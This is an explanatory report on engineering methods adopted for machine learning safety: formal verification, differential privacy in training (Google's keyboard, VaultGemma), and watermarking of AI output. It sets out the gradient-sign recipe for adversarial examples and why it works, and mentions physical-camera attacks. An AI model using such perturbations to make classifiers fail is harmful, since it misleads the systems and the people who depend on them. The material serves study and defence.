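# Methods borrowed from engineering: what has paid off in machine learning safety

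## What was borrowed, and what counts as paying off

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from examples. The result is a model, which is a mathematical function, now usually a neural network, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. During deployment, people run the trained model on new inputs. Such models recognise pedestrians, read X-rays and answer questions from the public. Researchers in machine learning safety study how these models fail and how to keep the failures from doing harm.

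Much machine learning safety research began with methods borrowed from engineering. Engineers developed mathematics and procedures to make ciphers, aircraft and railway signals dependable long before neural networks came into wide use. Researchers have since tried to apply these methods to machine learning, and this report calls each such adoption a transfer. Some transfers are now used in products, while others have produced many papers and little else. Comparing eleven of them gives some basis for asking what made the difference.

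### Five fields and their promises

A cryptographer begins with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can see, change and compute, and then proves that no attacker within those limits can break a cryptographic scheme. The proof usually assumes that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in practice. This is a guarantee in the strict sense, a mathematical statement that a property holds whenever the stated assumptions hold. It does not cover an attacker outside the threat model, such as a thief who bribes the person holding the key.

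In formal verification, an engineer writes a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do, and then proves that the design, such as a program or a circuit, meets it in every case the specification covers. A computer checks or finds the steps of the proof. A failed attempt often turns up a useful counterexample. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) lists the operating-system kernel seL4 and an authorization engine at Amazon's cloud business among the successes.

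Control theory deals with things that move, such as an aircraft or a robot arm. A controller repeatedly measures the state of the system and acts on the system, and the theory treats the controller and the physical system as one closed loop over time. The goal is to guarantee that the loop stays within bounds. One way is to define a set of safe states and prove that from each of them, some available action keeps the next state inside the set. The proof needs equations for how the system moves, and its reliability depends on how accurate those equations are.

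Reliability engineers accept that parts fail. They estimate how often failures will happen and with what consequences, trace each hazard back to the faults that could cause it, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a US expert committee, ranks the resulting systems among the most dependable ever built.

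Game theory studies agents with different aims who each choose based on what they expect the others to do. Given their aims and options, it predicts that they will settle at an equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing course alone. Designers can use this to choose rules under which self-interest leads to the result they want. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays only the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Proposals to have two AI models argue in front of a human judge draw on the same idea.

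### What machine learning changes

All five promises start from something an engineer can write down in advance, and a neural network comes with very little of that. Nobody wrote the rule a classifier uses to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. The rule is spread across the parameters, and reading them does not recover it. Engineers can check the code of ordinary software against a written description of what each component should do. The National Academies committee observes that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. These examples define the right answer only for the inputs they include.

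Inputs in use also differ from inputs in training. A patient's X-ray may show a disease that none of the training images contained, and the committee warns that methods for detecting such novelty rest on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. The committee also compares an image classifier that is right 97.0 percent of the time with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, one error in a billion. The classifier's error rate is about 30 million times higher. The committee judges that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap, so the system around the model has to.

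A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs means little once someone can deliberately search for inputs that cause failures. The standard illustration is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see and gave it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

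The recipe fits on one line. Let x be the image as a list of numbers, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, and J the cost that training drives down, so that a high J means a bad answer. The altered image is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the image, whether increasing or decreasing it would raise the loss. The attacker changes every number by the same small step ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

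The large effect of such small changes is easiest to understand in a model that only takes a weighted sum of its n inputs. If each input changes by ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. This rise grows with n, even though no input changes by more than ε. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so a step of 0.007 raises the sum by roughly a thousand times the average weight size. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply to them.

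Nobody can write down exactly what a panda looks like, but we can require a network to give the same label to every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. This requirement is exact enough to prove or refute for a given network. It covers only whether the label stays the same, not whether it is correct, so a network that labelled the panda and all its near copies "gibbon" would satisfy it.

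The threat model matters as much as the specification. The recipe needs the gradient, so the attacker must know the classifier's parameters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, call this a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and look at the answers. Early work also assumed that the attacker could feed numbers straight into the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, instead passed adversarial images through a phone camera, and the classifier still got a large fraction of them wrong. A threat model that treats a system as safe because it sees only through a camera is therefore wrong.

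Language models make both the specification and the threat model harder to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, contrast the old task, in which the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 and wins if the label is wrong, with the new one, in which the attacker may type anything and wins if the output is "harmful", a word with no formal definition. They add that even the old task remains largely unsolved after a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) presents vulnerability to small perturbations as normal for a type of network long common in image recognition. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs comparable to those in cryptography, and that engineers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

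### Levels of use and measured benefit

This section uses four levels to describe how far a transfer has got. The lowest is *published only*, where a method exists in papers and perhaps in their accompanying code. The second is a *maintained research tool*, which is software that somebody keeps working and that outsiders can run. The third is *part of a deployed product*. The highest is *required by a rule or company policy*, where an organisation that dropped the method would breach a law, a standard or its own commitments. A method can be at different levels in different industries, and it need not reach them in order, since a regulator can require something for which no good software exists.

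A method has a measured benefit when there is evidence that it reduces the harm it was meant to reduce, ideally from a comparison of what happens with it and without it. A method can have this benefit without being widely adopted. Formal methods have markedly cut the number of defects in the code of some transport projects, according to *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*, but they have not spread through the critical software industry, or even through the railways, where most of the success stories come from. A method can also be endorsed without strong evidence that it works. The European railway software standard EN 50128 marks formal methods as "highly recommended" for products at the highest safety levels, as the formal methods researcher Maurice ter Beek notes. But when Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018) reviewed the literature for their survey of 216 professionals, *Formal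 Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, they judged strong evidence of the methods' efficacy "scarce and largely anecdotal". Individual projects report good results, but few studies compare similar work done with and without the methods.

### The published record

A systematic review by Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, gives some idea of how far one family of borrowed methods has come. They searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to June 2025, found 916 papers, and kept 46 that applied a formal method to a learned component and reported empirical results. Twelve of the 46 compute or bound the set of outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs. Eleven translate the network and the desired property into logical formulas for an automatic solver. Nine use model checking, which explores the states of a simplified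 model of the system, and seven monitor the system while it runs. The other seven fall into four small groups.

Newcomb and Ochoa's account suggests that few of these methods reached practice, though they give no count. The studies concentrate on small or medium-sized networks and include little discussion of how the methods would fit into mainstream machine learning software. Many rely on small benchmarks with no validation in real conditions. In one study, Cofer and colleagues did flight-test a collision-avoidance network, alongside a monitor that could switch to a safe backup plan. Only one of the 46 studies dealt with chatbots, and its method assumed that the chatbot first turns each user request into structured data, which many chatbots do not do.

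Newcomb and Ochoa also excluded security research, preprints and grey literature such as company reports from their search, so their count would not include a method that a manufacturer uses but has not described in a journal article.

Failed transfers are documented even less. Seven of the 46 studies discussed their own limitations explicitly, and six more did so in part. Researchers tend to write up what worked. For example, ter Beek and colleagues (2024) assembled a broad range of successful industrial applications of formal methods, but collections of abandoned ones are much harder to find. Companies have little reason to announce that they tried a method and dropped it. Interview studies also lean towards enthusiasts. Of the 30 people Brugger and colleagues interviewed, 17 help to develop tools that they use, a bias the researchers acknowledge. So when a method has no known users, readers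 can rarely tell from the published record whether people tried it and gave up, never tried it, or are using it quietly.

### Six candidate explanations

Formal methods in ordinary software have the longest history of partial success, and practitioners' accounts of it suggest several possible reasons why some methods spread and others do not. Experience with attacks on machine learning suggests other possible reasons.

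1. Someone can state the property exactly. Of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, 11 contained the view that verification works only with well-defined requirements, or is of limited use without them. "Keep the label fixed within ε" passes this test. "Never produce harmful text" does not.

2. The method works without an understanding of the network. A monitor that overrides a dangerous steering command has to know about speeds and distances and can ignore the parameters altogether. A method that reasons through every layer gets harder to apply as networks grow.

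3. Its cost is bearable. Ten of the 29 interviewees weighed cost against benefit when they explained why verification had not spread, and one called it "ridiculously expensive". Money is only part of this. A method may also slow training down, make the model less accurate, or oblige engineers to repair a proof each time the software changes.

4. Someone demands it, whether a regulator, a customer or the company's own management. Gleirscher and Marmsoler draw on earlier research in which an organisational mandate was one of three influences on whether developers intended to use a method. Demand probably also follows the stakes: 22 of the 29 interviewees named the criticality of the software as a key criterion for when verification is useful.

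5. Good software exists. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, credit mature tools for the established place of formal methods in safety-critical industry. Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020), in *Formal Methods*, describe the overwhelming majority of the field's tools as research prototypes without professional maintenance. Both can be true if a few good tools carry most of the industrial use.

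6. The guarantee covers the threat people face. A proof about invisible changes to single pixels is no help with a stop sign that somebody has visibly defaced.

These explanations overlap. A legal requirement creates a market for good software, good software lowers the cost, and a regulator can more easily require a property that somebody has already defined exactly. With six explanations and eleven cases, no statistical test can distinguish between them. But a method that spread without the supposed condition, or that met the condition and did not spread, can still count against an explanation.

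## Differential privacy in model training

A language model can repeat parts of its training text word for word. Companies fine-tune models (train existing models further) on clinical notes, customer records and internal letters, so someone who types the right opening words may get the rest of a real person's record. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, distinguish this from membership inference, in which the attacker only works out whether a given record was in the training set. Membership inference can also do harm, for instance if everyone in the set was a patient at the same clinic. Removing names before training gives too little protection, according to Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

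Differential privacy, which came to machine learning from cryptography, addresses both leaks by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model.

### The definition

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined differential privacy in 2006, in papers at two cryptography conferences. The definition applies to any procedure A that takes in a dataset, uses some randomness and produces an output. Here the output is a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

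Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The factor e^ε caps the ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. The term δ is a small extra allowance, which Google sets at 10⁻¹⁰ for its keyboard. When δ is negligible, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7 for ε = 0.994, 7.4 for ε = 2, and 880,000 for ε = 13.69.

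Suppose a model trained without Anna's messages has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a certain sentence with her address. Adding her messages to the training set can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million at ε = 0.994, but to nearly nine in ten at ε = 13.69. The privacy guarantee also limits membership inference. An attacker who starts out thinking it equally likely that Anna's data were in the set or not can end up at most 73 percent sure at ε = 0.994, 88 percent sure at ε = 2, and nearly certain at ε = 13.69. These are upper limits, and the real change may be far smaller.

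The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever the attacker already knows about the other people in the dataset. It also survives anything people later do with the model, because further computation on the output cannot undo the protection. It does not stop a model from learning something about a person that follows from everyone else's data, such as how people in her town spell a street name.

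### Clipping, noise and accounting

Most models learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. An unusual example, such as a message containing a passport number, can produce a large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the parameters.

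Abadi and colleagues published a private version, DP-SGD, in 2016. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the algorithm shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction, a step known as clipping. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the sum, and divides by the batch size B:

g̃ = (1/B) · [ Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ; x)) + σ · C · N(0, I) ].

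Here ℓ(θ; x) is the loss on example x under parameters θ, and N(0, I) is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, one for each parameter. The number σ sets the amount of noise. Training then continues as usual, with g̃ in place of the true average gradient.

Clipping is needed because the noise must be large enough to hide the biggest effect one example could have. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani point out that computing this effect exactly is intractable in general, so DP-SGD imposes a limit instead of deriving one. The formula also shows why private training needs large batches. As B grows, the noise in the average shrinks, while the part of the gradient the examples share does not. Neither clipping nor noise depends on what the parameters mean, so engineers can use the same method on a keyboard model and a chatbot.

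One noisy step satisfies the definition, but training takes many thousands of steps, and each of them leaks a little. The definition became usable for training because these leaks add up in a predictable way, a property known as composition. In the simplest version, the ε values add: 100,000 steps with ε₀ = 0.001 each give a total of 100, which is worthless. But the leaks rarely all point the same way, and a sharper theorem takes advantage of this. For k steps, the total is at most

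ε₀ · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1),

at the price of an extra δ. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ the same 100,000 steps come to about 2.2. The main term grows with the square root of the number of steps, so long training runs remain affordable.

Accounting programs now use still tighter methods to track privacy loss. One common method, zero-concentrated differential privacy, records the loss of each step as a number ρ. The program adds these numbers and converts the total into ε and δ. In DP-SGD, the program can also calculate a lower loss when batches are chosen at random, because an attacker does not know which steps used a given example. Google publishes open-source libraries for clipping, noise and accounting, so engineers do not need to write a new privacy proof for each model.

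The main drawbacks of differential privacy are extra computing and lower accuracy. Calculating a separate gradient for each example takes more memory and time than calculating one for the whole batch. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise levels and without noise, to find the best use of a given amount of computing. For the same amount of computing, the best model was typically at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. More computing sometimes brought almost no improvement unless the dataset or ε also grew. But well-chosen model sizes, batch sizes and numbers of steps matched the baseline configurations with 5 to 100 times less computing.

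### Google's keyboard

The largest documented use of differential privacy in model training is in Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones. Small language models on the phone suggest the next word and correct typing errors. They learn best from what people type, which includes passwords, addresses and private conversations.

For years Google trained these models by federated learning, in which each phone computes a model update from its own text and sends only the update to the server. The finished model can still memorise the text, so Google began clipping the updates and adding noise. Phones take part only when they are idle and charging, so the server cannot draw random batches. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD whose privacy guarantee does not rely on random sampling. The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes throughout training.

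*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that the first Gboard language model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, for Spanish in Spain, had ε = 8.9 in 2022. By February 2024, Gboard had more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Google also required the guarantee for every future launch of a Gboard language model trained on user data, which puts the method at this report's highest level of use, a requirement of company policy.

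Google achieved the best value, 0.994, for Portuguese in Brazil by drawing on more than 12,000 phones in each round of training, instead of the usual 6,500, and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. This is possible only for a language with a great many users. In live tests, the Gboard models did about as well as earlier models without the guarantee, or clearly better than the non-neural models they replaced.

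Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, reported that every Gboard production model trained on user data now had the differential privacy guarantee, since Google had replaced the remaining older models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new training system that Google put into production in 2026. Phones now upload encrypted text, and only published programs running in secure server hardware can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect those programs to check how the noise is added, whereas under the old system they had to trust the server.

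Because the new system collects all the uploads before training starts, it can also spread them out evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training for an English model, no phone's data was used more than three times, compared with up to eight times before. With less repetition, less noise gives the same protection. Google tested an English model from the new system against the production model on live keyboards, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Typing speed and the rate at which users corrected suggestions stayed about the same, while ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215 and training time fell from two months to three weeks. ε grows roughly with the square root of ρ, so it fell proportionally less, from about 8 to about 4.5 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The models are still tiny, and the largest so far has 10 million parameters.

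These results show that Google can provide the guarantee while keeping typing quality acceptable. The tests did not measure what an attacker could extract, so they do not show how much the guarantee reduces leakage from the keyboard.

### Apple, Microsoft and the public registry

Outside Google, most documented deployments produce statistics rather than trained models. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines lists them in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Apple, for example, has iPhones and Macs add noise to their data before sending it, and uses the results to find popular emojis (ε = 4), new words that many people type (ε = 16), and websites that crash its browser or drain the battery (ε = 8 for both together). These values are per user per day. In theory, the privacy loss adds up over the days on which a device contributes, but Apple also removes identifiers and mixes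 the reports, which presumably strengthens the actual protection. Daly and colleagues note that Apple has trained models for Siri and its keyboard by federated learning, but federated learning alone does not guarantee differential privacy.

Microsoft's practice is closer to Google's. It trained the model that suggests replies in its Office programs with ε = 4. A company blog post cited by Desfontaines suggests that Microsoft has a standing policy of using this value for private machine learning, applied to each user's data over six months.

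Comparing such entries by ε alone can be misleading. For Google's keyboard models, Google reports ε values of 0.994 to 13.69, and Desfontaines reports 0.69 to 10.61. Both ranges are correct, because Google fixed δ at 10⁻¹⁰ and Desfontaines converted the figures to δ = 10⁻⁵. The privacy unit, whose presence or absence the guarantee hides, matters even more. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers whose paper left the unit unclear. Readers could have thought the guarantee covered each person, but it covered only whether a person had travelled between two particular areas in a given week. The researchers published a clarification after others pointed this out.

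NIST has issued guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees, which treat choices like the privacy unit as part of the guarantee. The guidelines do not require anyone to use differential privacy. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) draws on them to design a standard description of a deployment, and uses it to describe 21 real cases. A public registry that incorporates much of this work opened in September 2025, along with a proposal that NIST host it. The 16 practitioners who tried the prototype liked the idea, but some worried that publishing their choices could attract regulators or critics. If the companies with the weakest settings don't take part for that reason, the registry will make common practice look better than it is.

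### VaultGemma

Gboard's models are small and do one job. A general language model trained with differential privacy from the first step is a harder test. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google released in 2025. The model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models.

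The team cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens. They trained with DP-SGD for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. Each batch used about 518,000 sequences, so a given sequence enters roughly four batches in the whole run. The resulting privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its next 50 with the original. A match was exact if every token agreed and approximate if up to 10 percent differed. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while all the non-private Gemma models produced some, including the Gemma 2 models trained on the same data with a similar recipe. This is the closest thing to a measured benefit of private pretraining, but the comparison is imperfect because VaultGemma learned less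 overall, and a weaker model may repeat less text for that reason alone.

The price shows in the benchmark scores:

| Benchmark (percent correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing the likeliest continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
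| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Because GPT-2 dates from 2019, Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. They expect further research to narrow the gap.

There is no public evidence that any developer has pretrained a frontier model with differential privacy. When VaultGemma came out, it was the largest model pretrained this way whose parameters anyone could download, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it as their test case in 2026. A company could have trained a larger one without announcing it, but the results of McKenna and colleagues suggest why none would want to. For the same computing budget, the developer would get a much smaller or weaker model, and customers compare models on capability.

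### Where the guarantee stops

Several Gboard models have an ε near or above 10, and the factor of 880,000 rules out almost nothing. By the convention Xu and Zhang follow, ε = 1 counts as strong for machine learning and ε = 10 as reasonable, so the keyboard model with the weakest guarantee fails even the looser standard. Defenders reply that the mathematics assumes the worst possible attacker and dataset, and that real attackers do much worse.

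Researchers can test this reply with a privacy audit. They train a model on data that includes some planted records, attack it, and measure how often the attack identifies a planted record and how often it flags a record that wasn't in the data. Under differential privacy, the rate of correct hits can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. An attack that finds half of the planted records with a 1 percent false alarm rate therefore proves that the true ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. If the privacy accountant calculated an ε of 13.69, the gap suggests that the model is more private than the calculated guarantee. Xu and Zhang (2024) interpret the audit research this way.

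An audit gives only a lower limit on privacy loss, which a better attack could raise. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani note that newer membership attacks have made weakly defended models look much worse than earlier tests did. A large ε with a good audit therefore amounts to ordinary security testing, which provides useful evidence but no proof about untried attacks.

VaultGemma's privacy unit protects individuals less well than Gboard's. Its guarantee covers one sequence, but one person's details may appear on many web pages. The team's sampling could also draw the same document up to seven times, and the accounting treats each copy as a separate unit. For someone whose details appear in seven sequences, ε = 2 becomes ε = 14, which corresponds to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. Gboard can use the phone as its unit because each phone's text arrives separately. Nobody can sort the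 web by the people it mentions, so a per-person guarantee is probably unachievable for web text. Sequence-level protection still helps someone whose details appear only once, such as in a leaked file. It does less for someone whose address is on a hundred pages, but that address is already largely public.

Most private training also starts from a model that was pretrained without any privacy protection. Google first trains its keyboard models on public text because this improves both their accuracy and the ε they can reach, but the privacy guarantee covers only the later training on users' typing. Sinha and colleagues object that calling such models "private" creates a false sense of security. The public text may contain personal information that its subjects never meant to publish, and private fine-tuning does not erase what the model has already memorised. Google now generates some of the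 keyboard models' pretraining text with large language models, which raised next-word accuracy after pretraining by 22.8 percent in relative terms over web text. Developers can also inspect the generated text before using it. Using generated text reduces the exposure of personal information, but the large models that write it were themselves trained on web text, so the formal guarantee still covers only the training on users' data.

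Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani object instead that DP-SGD protects against the wrong attacker. Its guarantee holds even against someone who has all the model's parameters, while most users of commercial chatbots see only the answers. Developers therefore give up accuracy for protection they may not need. The alternative is to protect each answer as the model produces it, but every answer then uses up some of the privacy budget, and a single page of text contains hundreds of tokens. A privately trained model, by contrast, can answer any number of questions without using more of the budget.

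Their own method reduces this drawback by adding noise only where it matters. They fine-tune 128 copies of a model on overlapping halves of the private data and let the copies vote on each token. When all the copies agree, the choice does not reveal which half was used, so no noise is necessary. In an experiment with a small GPT-2 model, the method kept 74 percent of the benefit of fine-tuning while limiting membership inference to 51.08 percent success after a million tokens, barely better than guessing. However, it relies on a different definition of privacy, which assumes a known distribution of secrets instead of the worst case. It also failed to stop verbatim repetition. When the researchers forced copies to memorise a planted string, the system still printed it, although an attacker could not tell from the output whether the string was in the chosen half.

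Whether DP-SGD's threat model is too strict depends on the product. Gboard's models sit on users' phones and VaultGemma's parameters are free to download, so an attacker can get the parameters of either, and the stricter threat model is the right one. The complaint that it is too strict is much stronger for a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, at least as long as nobody steals the model.

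### Privacy and false statements

Ramesh and colleagues found another drawback in 2026. In their experiments, privately trained models stated more falsehoods. Because such models are trained to learn little from any single record, they might have been expected to say less about rare facts instead.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write articles from their titles. They then used a second model to check each claim against the original article. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J's original training data, 37.7 percent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8 percent after differentially private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6 percent at ε = 8. The drop at ε = 16 was not statistically significant. On science topics, the share of correct claims fell from 56.1 percent to about 53.5 percent at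 either setting. The automatic checker's results matched human readers' judgments only loosely on some questions, but the human readers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

Private pretraining had a larger effect. On the science articles, VaultGemma got 39.5 percent of claims right, and the non-private Gemma 3 model of the same size got 50.4 percent. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though OpenAI trained it before the articles existed and VaultGemma was probably trained on them.

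The researchers attribute the problem to the noise, which spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. In a smaller experiment, they taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. These thresholds come from a small dataset and are not general limits, since VaultGemma's enormous batches let it learn some facts at ε = 2. But the underlying conflict is general, because the training algorithm cannot distinguish a fact that appears in one document from a secret that appears in one document, and the guarantee limits how much it can learn from either.

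Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J had learned in ordinary pretraining. For a product that has to state facts, this favours the keyboard's approach of public pretraining followed by private training on user data. That approach gives no privacy guarantee to the people mentioned in the pretraining data.

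## Watermarks and signed records for AI-generated content

Cryptography offers ways to show that a text or picture came from a model. The alternative is software that guesses from features such as writing style. Dathathri, See and colleagues note in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024) that such software does poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often.

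A watermark is a statistical pattern in the content itself that someone with a secret key can test for. A signed record is stored in the same file as the content, and anyone can check it. Neither proves that a given model produced a given output from a given input. Zero-knowledge proofs are used for that.

### Tilting the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then drawing one at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a way to bias this draw. Before each token, the program feeds the preceding tokens and a secret key into a pseudorandom function. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look random to anyone without the key. The output selects a fraction γ of the vocabulary as that step's "green list". The program then adds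 a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by e^δ. The list changes from step to step, so the scheme does not favour any word throughout the text.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recomputes the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the score is

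z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ)).

Suppose the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary and the text has 200 words, counting each word as one token. A writer without the key would use about 50 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 · 0.25 · 0.75), or about 6.1. A text with 90 green words therefore scores 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one unmarked text in a billion would score that high. If the detector flags everything above 4, which here takes 75 green words, it will wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A university that checked a million honest essays would flag about 30.

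Short texts are harder to test. In a text of 50 words, the same 45 percent of green words gives a score of only 3.3. The watermark also needs places where more than one token is plausible. If green tokens hold 25 percent of the probability at some step, δ = 2 raises their share to 71 percent. If a token that isn't green holds 99 percent, the same δ raises the green share from 1 percent to only 7 percent. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia", where only "Mathematica" can follow. Code has many such places, so it carries a weaker watermark than an essay does.

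### SynthID-Text and its test in Gemini

The green-list scheme makes the model choose some words more often than usual, which can make the text worse. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described by Dathathri and colleagues, avoids this by using tournament sampling. The program hashes the key and the last four tokens to get a random seed, then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round of a tournament. It draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, eight for a three-round tournament, and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher number for that round wins, with ties broken at random. The final winner becomes the next token.

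Suppose the two candidates are "overcast" and "grey". Without the key, their numbers are effectively random, so each word wins half the time. If both candidates are "grey", "grey" wins. Overall, the winner has the same probabilities as a single ordinary draw, so averaged over the possible seeds, the model chooses each word as often as it would have otherwise.

Someone with the key can look for the watermark by averaging the numbers over all rounds and all tokens. In ordinary text the average is 0.5. In watermarked text, when two different words meet in the first round, the winner's number averages 0.75, because at least one of them has a 1 three-quarters of the time. If a share c of the pairs consists of the same word twice, the average is 0.75 − 0.25c, which falls to 0.5 when the model is certain of the next word. Later rounds add less because each round uses up some of the available choice.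 The researchers generally used 30 rounds.

Google tested whether users noticed the watermark by sending a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01 percent and the share of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02 percent. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions from Gemma, one of Google's downloadable models, with and without the watermark. They showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking slowed Gemma's text generation by 0.57 percent.

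These tests give good evidence that the watermark costs users almost nothing. They did not measure whether anyone was deceived less often.

### Present reach

Google put SynthID-Text into its Gemini chatbots in 2024, which Dathathri and colleagues believe was the first large deployment of a text watermark. It is less clear whether Google also watermarks text that other companies' programs request from Gemini. In a question on Google's developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the owner of a small games business reported finding no definite statement about this.

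Anthropic has adopted a version of SynthID-Text for new Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the watermark applies to models launched in the EU after August 2, 2026, wherever people use them. Anthropic uses its own key, so Google's detector cannot find Claude's mark. In August, Anthropic said it would soon offer a detector.

Related methods for images, video and audio have spread much further. By Google's count, 180 billion images and videos carried its SynthID watermarks as of October (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). An earlier Google announcement, summarised by daily.dev, gave a count of over 100 billion, plus 60,000 years of audio, and listed OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs as adopters. In October Google also opened a public detector for images, video and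 audio. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) points out that finding no watermark does not show that a person made the file, because it may have come from a company whose marks the detector does not cover.

### What "undetectable" means

Anthropic describes its pattern as undetectable to the reader. Cryptographers use the word for a much stronger property. In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir require that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it chooses its own prompts and studies all the answers. Let M be the original model and M_k the same model watermarked with key k. For every algorithm A that runs in polynomial time,

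| Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries M_k] − Pr[A outputs 1 when it queries M] | ≤ negl(λ).

Here λ sets the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in λ. The definition also ensures that the watermark doesn't make the answers worse in any way that an efficient program could measure, because that program could then tell the two models apart.

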